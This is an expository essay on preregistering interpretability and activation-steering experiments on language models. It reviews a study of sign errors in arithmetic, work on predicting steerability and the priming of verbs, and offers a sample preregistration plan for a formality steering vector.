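In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) preregistered a test of the common assumption that once researchers know where a model makes a decision, they can change it there. They studied a one-token decision, whether to write a plus or a minus during a long calculation. Models sometimes write the wrong sign but do everything else correctly. In one case, a single wrong sign led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83.

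Five models attempted two kinds of problem, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. Each solution was then replayed, stopping just before the sign, to measure the sign's lead, the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. Applying the model's final output step to each earlier layer showed where this lead was largest. In 70% to 100% of errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network.

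The direction they removed, d, came from the model's output weights. They subtracted the weights for "+" from those for "−", adjusted for the model's final normalisation and scaled the result to length one. The intervention is

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation of a direction. A larger α reverses the sign of the component along d. For example, if h has a component of 1.1 along d, α = 3 leaves −2.2.

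Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction d and the pass marks, and kept another 2,253 for the test. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they committed a plan for each model to git, which records successive versions of files. Each plan listed the chosen layers, the held-out cases and six predictions. For most models, they predicted roughly that the sign's lead would peak late, that the chosen layers would push towards the written sign, that d would separate minus from plus, that removing d would weaken the wrong sign, that related interventions would affect correct answers in a stated way, and that steering would reverse errors while a random direction of equal size would do nothing. For Phi-4, they predicted that the interventions would fail.

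In this table, the share of errors peaking late covers every determinant error with a clear lead, from both the 1,000 cases and the held-out ones. The other columns cover held-out cases only. The reversals and the falls in lead are for solutions with a sign error in which the model had written a minus, with α = 3:

| Model | Determinant errors peaking late | Minus signs reversed, determinants | Minus signs reversed, integration | Average fall in lead, determinants | Predictions passed |
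| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 | 5.4 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 8.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 | 4.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 | 1.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 | 9.0 | 6 of 6 |

Across the discovery and held-out cases, the random direction reversed one sign in 923. In Llama, subtracting d also made 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs. d therefore represents "minus" rather than "mistake", so nobody could use it to correct a model's algebra. The scores cover only the next sign in a replayed solution, because the models often failed to finish new solutions at high strengths.

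### What the 23 passes include

Agarwal and colleagues set out to test six predictions on each of five models. They withdrew one pass mark for Gemma on the day they set it, before measuring anything, which left 29 predictions. Of these, 23 passed. They called five of the other six near-misses and one a miss, and reported them all.

The count includes Llama's steering prediction, which was added later and labelled exploratory. Without that prediction, the total is 22 of 28. The count excludes the 13 of 14 result from Llama's integration task because that task had a separate plan, and its results met 11 of the plan's 12 pass marks. With only 14 cases behind the 13 of 14 result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 99%.

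Gemma did badly because the plan named layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data later showed that layers 58 and 60 mattered more. An appendix explains this and scores the plan as written. However, the main text describes layers 58 and 60 as the ones fixed in advance. Gemma's steering results in the table come from those two layers, so they are better read as exploratory.

The thresholds for confirming a prediction also varied between models. Steering counted as a success in Gemma if it reversed at least 5% of errors, while the predicted failure in Phi-4 allowed up to 10%, so a rate of 7% would have confirmed both predictions. The measured rates were 27% in Gemma and 4% in Phi-4, so the overlap made no difference here, but such overlaps are worth checking for. Similar results were also labeled differently. In both Gemma and Qwen, d separated the signs in the wrong order at the main layers,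 but this counted as a near-miss for Gemma and a miss for Qwen.

Removing d from the layers chosen for Phi-4 had already done nothing useful in the discovery cases, so the predicted failure was mostly a prediction that new cases would resemble old ones. The test was still worth running because it guards against a lucky first sample, but a correct prediction here doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen Phi-4's resistance from a theory.

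### Knowing where and being able to change it

Phi-4 is the main evidence that location doesn't guarantee control, but this evidence depends on the measure. Subtracting d lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by an average of 9.0 logits, more than in any other model. The wrong signs remained because their median lead had started at 17.8 logits. Measured by the change in log-odds, Phi-4 would have been one of the easiest models to steer.

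Whether Phi-4's circuit counts as located also depends on what "located" means. The last quarter of Phi-4 contains ten layers, and a late peak isn't specific to errors, since the signs in simple subtractions also peaked late in four of the five models. Phi-4 writes the sign across about 15 layers. Removing d from all five chosen layers at once lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19, compared with 2.70 for random sets of five layers. By a stricter standard, Phi-4's circuit is the least well located of the five models' circuits.

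Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a layer's type predicts control better than its position. Stamp layers push towards minus regardless of what the model is writing, while amplifier layers strengthen the sign already present. The researchers propose that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their own results don't fit this well, since Llama, their clearest amplifier, had the highest reversal rate, while Qwen, their clearest stamp, reached only 24% and 40%.

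Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a related mismatch in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Causal tracing, a kind of activation patching used to locate where a model recalls a fact, did not predict where editing the weights would succeed. Edits worked at layers that tracing had not singled out, whereas in Phi-4, steering failed at the layers that the researchers had singled out. Finding the right place was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Location was still informative within the other models. Removing d from Llama's layer 79 with α = 2 reversed 32 of 204 determinant errors, and removing it from layer 50 reversed two. The larger effect at layer 79 is less surprising given that d comes from the output weights and layer 79 is next to the output.

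### When the plan goes wrong

In 2026, before running his study of circuit explanations, Mahale wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either result as a surprise. He also kept a log of deviations from his plan, which he could add to but not delete from, and noted whether he had made each change before or after seeing the result it affected. The results contradicted one of his registered hypotheses, and he reported it as rejected.

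Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a model. In the fourth, they failed to commit one set of file fingerprints before the first replication run. They recorded the deviation and downgraded every result of that study to descriptive. The lapse was clerical, but it removed part of the evidence that nothing had changed.

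Xu and Chen's work also showed that a plan fixed in advance doesn't protect against faulty software. In an earlier experiment, the software had been sending the model the correct answers, and repeating the experiment through the same software produced the same improvement. When Xu and Chen later planted defects on purpose, replication reproduced the false effect in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. The researcher steering a model to write formal notes therefore also needs someone to read the actual prompts.

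In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how different models represent the same inputs and labeled each result as preregistered or exploratory. Preregistered tests confirmed their main predictions in two simple theoretical models, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

A failed prediction is most useful when it is exact. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) measured how one model responds to messages from others, then used this to calculate what a group of 32 would do. He predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible once each agent read fewer than 6.4 of its 31 sources on average. In 1,414 group runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording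 of the claims, which biased the model towards one answer before it read any messages. After he measured this bias for eight claims in a second model, the calculation matched 15 of 16 conditions. If he had predicted only that reading fewer messages would change the outcome, he might never have looked for the cause.

### An author's timestamp and a public registry

Most of these researchers recorded their plans in their own repositories. A git commit has a hash that changes if anyone alters a file, so readers can check that the plan is the one the author committed. The date is weaker evidence because it comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. Pushing the commit to a public host before the experiment helps if the host keeps its own record of when the commit arrived.

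A registry such as the Open Science Framework dates each plan and keeps a copy that the author can't change. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, add that people can find a registered study even if nobody publishes its results. They can find it only if the plan is public. As Hofman and colleagues note, authors can keep a registered plan private until they choose to release it, so a researcher could register five plans and release only the one whose prediction came true.

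Git is better than a public registration form at storing the details of an experiment on a model. Agarwal and colleagues froze the exact cases and layer choices along with the predictions, and a short web form would not have room for all of these. Researchers can easily use both by putting the commit's hash in a public registration. Neither rules out that the researcher had already run the experiment.

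### Forecasting how well steering will work

Researchers usually steer language models by trial and error. A theory of why steering works should also predict where it will work, and researchers can now make such predictions to some extent using two sets of measurements.

Billa uses an output-step score, the share of prompts on which a layer already gives the right word, to forecast how well steering will work. In Llama-8B, the score for continents peaked at about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering them typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. In two small models, steering at the recommended layer changed answers from London to Paris, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Scores from a model with 1.5 billion parameters also predicted which concepts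 could be steered in Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

The strong correlations come from 24 concepts in a uniform format, each with two possible answers. Across the five more varied sets that Billa also used, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Billa attributes this to differences in the tasks, such as the number of possible answers. That explanation is reasonable, but the concepts people want to steer also differ in these ways.

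Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, instead looked at the activations from which a steering vector is computed. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (S₁ + S₂)

Here |v| is the length of the difference between the two averages, and S₁ and S₂ are the total variances within the two groups. If the formal and informal averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4 / 16 = 0.25. Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how steeply the log-odds rose with steering strength. In artificial data with a known direction, a high ratio meant that the computed vector pointed close to that direction.

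The researcher couldn't tell from a high ratio what v represents, since length could separate her two sets of emails just as cleanly. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions, so a vector with a high ratio might still make free text less fluent.

Both studies calculate the predictor without steering, but they judge it by its correlation with existing results. A stricter test would fit the relationship on some concepts, publish a numerical prediction for each of the others, and only then run the steering experiments on those. The choice of new models also matters, because in the sign-error study a late, strong peak in the output-step measurement was associated with the least success in Phi-4.

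### A graded prediction from psycholinguistics

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) took their predictions from research on how people use verbs. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form over the other. People also tend to reuse a form they have just heard, which psychologists call priming.

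Zhou and colleagues computed steering vectors from sentences with 22 such verbs and added them to a model as it processed new sentences. They measured its preference for the "to" form as

preference = p("to" form) / (p("to" form) + p(other form))

A verb's bias, b, is its average preference without priming. The researchers fitted a direction in the steering vectors that tracked b, then edited each vector along it. In one condition they changed b to 1 − b, so 0.8 became 0.2. In another they set b to 0 for every verb, and in a third they set it to 1.

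If the model uses this direction, plotting preference against each verb's original bias should give a sloping line for the unedited vectors, the opposite slope after the flip, and two flat lines when the edit gives every verb the same bias. The results in Llama-2-13B matched this prediction, and those in two smaller Llama models were similar. A vector that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to produce all four lines.

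People show stronger priming when a verb appears in a form it rarely takes, as if they learn more from a surprise. The second prediction, that steering would reproduce this pattern, failed. The vectors contained information about surprise, and editing it had the expected kind of effect, but ordinary steering didn't produce the human pattern. This limits the theory, because the vectors capture a verb's bias but not the whole process of learning from a prompt.

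### Harder than "the behaviour will change"

With enough prompts, nearly any vector detectably changes nearly any behaviour. In the study of 67 behaviours, the average vector altered between a third and a half of the other behaviours. Suppose, then, that an arbitrary vector has a 40% chance of changing formality, and the researcher's theory predicts a change with 90% probability. Popper's ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, so a success is only weak evidence for her theory.

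Suppose a researcher predicts that formality will rise in proportion to α, fall when α is negative, and fall more in letters to ambassadors than in notes to brothers when she ablates v. Her theory might give all three results only a 70% chance of occurring together, because any one of them could fail. If they would occur together 5% of the time were the theory false, the likelihood ratio is 14.

More data makes "formality will change" easier to confirm, because even a trivial change becomes significant, but it makes "formality will rise by 0.8 to 1.2 points" easier to refute, because a more precise estimate can show that the rise is outside that range. An exact prediction can still come true for the wrong reason. For example, a vector for length could also make formality rise in proportion to α. Predictions on which the rival explanations disagree therefore count most.

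### What carries over from psychology

Rerunning an experiment on a language model may take a minute, while rerunning a psychology study requires recruiting more people. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues' objection that preregistration has little point "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". She replies that running experiments so quickly and cheaply makes it easier to search for a version that works. To demonstrate this, she tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been given. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

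Because experiments on models are so easy to run, a researcher can also tune everything in private and then register the setup that worked best. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. Private tuning does limited harm to a narrow claim, because if v works at layer 18 on the practice prompts by luck, it will probably fail on new ones. It does more harm to a general claim such as "models represent formality along one direction", because readers don't see the models in which the claim failed.

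New test data is also easy to produce. Agarwal and colleagues generated fresh problems by computer, though they needed 4,050 determinants to collect enough errors from Gemma and only 675 for Qwen. But a researcher can also generate 20 test sets in private and register the one that passes. She can avoid this suspicion by having a colleague write the test prompts after she registers. A stronger safeguard, which Xu and Chen credit to Thomas and colleagues, is to test the prediction on the first suitable model released after the plan, since nobody could have tuned anything on a model that didn't exist yet.

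Large numbers of prompts can give false confidence, because the conclusion usually concerns concepts or models. If the effect of steering varies between concepts with a standard deviation of s₁, and between prompts with a standard deviation of s₂, the standard error of the average is

√(s₁² / C + s₂² / (C × P))

for C concepts with P prompts each. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, testing one concept on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 1.0 for the average over concepts. Testing 20 concepts on 50 prompts each takes the same number of runs and gives 0.23. The same applies to models. The sign-error study has thousands of cases, but any rule about which models resist steering rests on five.

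Experiments on models largely avoid some of psychology's difficulties. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without v, and the first run leaves no memory that could affect the second. She doesn't need two groups of people who might differ by chance, and she can rarely justify a small sample of prompts. But she is just as tempted as a psychologist to change the measure after a disappointing result.

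### A sample plan for the formality vector

A plan for the running example could fit on a page. The thresholds are illustrative, and each researcher would have to justify her own.

| Item | What the researcher registers |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | In one named version of one model, a direction at layer 15 represents formality, and the model uses it when writing English emails. |
| Earlier trials | Every layer, vector, prompt set and model she has already tried, with the results. |
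| Direction recipe | Average layer-15 activation over 200 formal emails minus the average over 200 informal ones. People have sorted the emails, and the two sets match in length and topic. |
| Rule for strength | On 50 practice prompts, try α = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Keep the largest value at which fluency falls by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Do not look at formality. |
| Test prompts | 200 new prompts on 20 topics, which a colleague writes after registration. |
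| Main outcome | Change in average formality from 1 to 7, as rated by three people who don't know which notes are steered. |
| Graded predictions | Formality rises from −α to 0 to α/2 to α. Ablating v lowers formality more in letters to ambassadors than in notes to brothers. |
| Controls | A vector for length and one from shuffled labels, both scaled to the size of v. For usefulness, compare with adding "write formally" to the prompt. |
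| Side effects | Notes may grow by up to 20%. Missing deadlines, wrong answers in arithmetic and unsafe replies to jailbreaks may each rise by no more than 2 percentage points. |
| Pass mark | A rise of at least 1 point, with a 95% interval entirely above 0.5; at least twice the rise from either control vector; the right direction on at least 80% of prompts; and both graded predictions correct. |
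| Deviations | Log each change with its date, the reason and whether she had seen the results. Report the planned analysis alongside the new one. Exclude only empty or cut-off notes, and count them. |

She registers this before computing v. After applying the rule for strength, she adds the chosen α and the hash of the file containing v to the registration. She asks her colleague for the test prompts only after that. This follows Hofman and colleagues' two stages and lets her use practice data while keeping the final test fixed.

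She also decides in advance how to interpret a partial success. If formality rises but ablation changes nothing, she can claim that v steers the model, but not that the model ordinarily uses v. If the results meet every criterion except the limit on unsafe replies, the vector is effective but not specific enough to use. If the length vector raises formality as much as v does, the claim fails, even if the notes are two points more formal.
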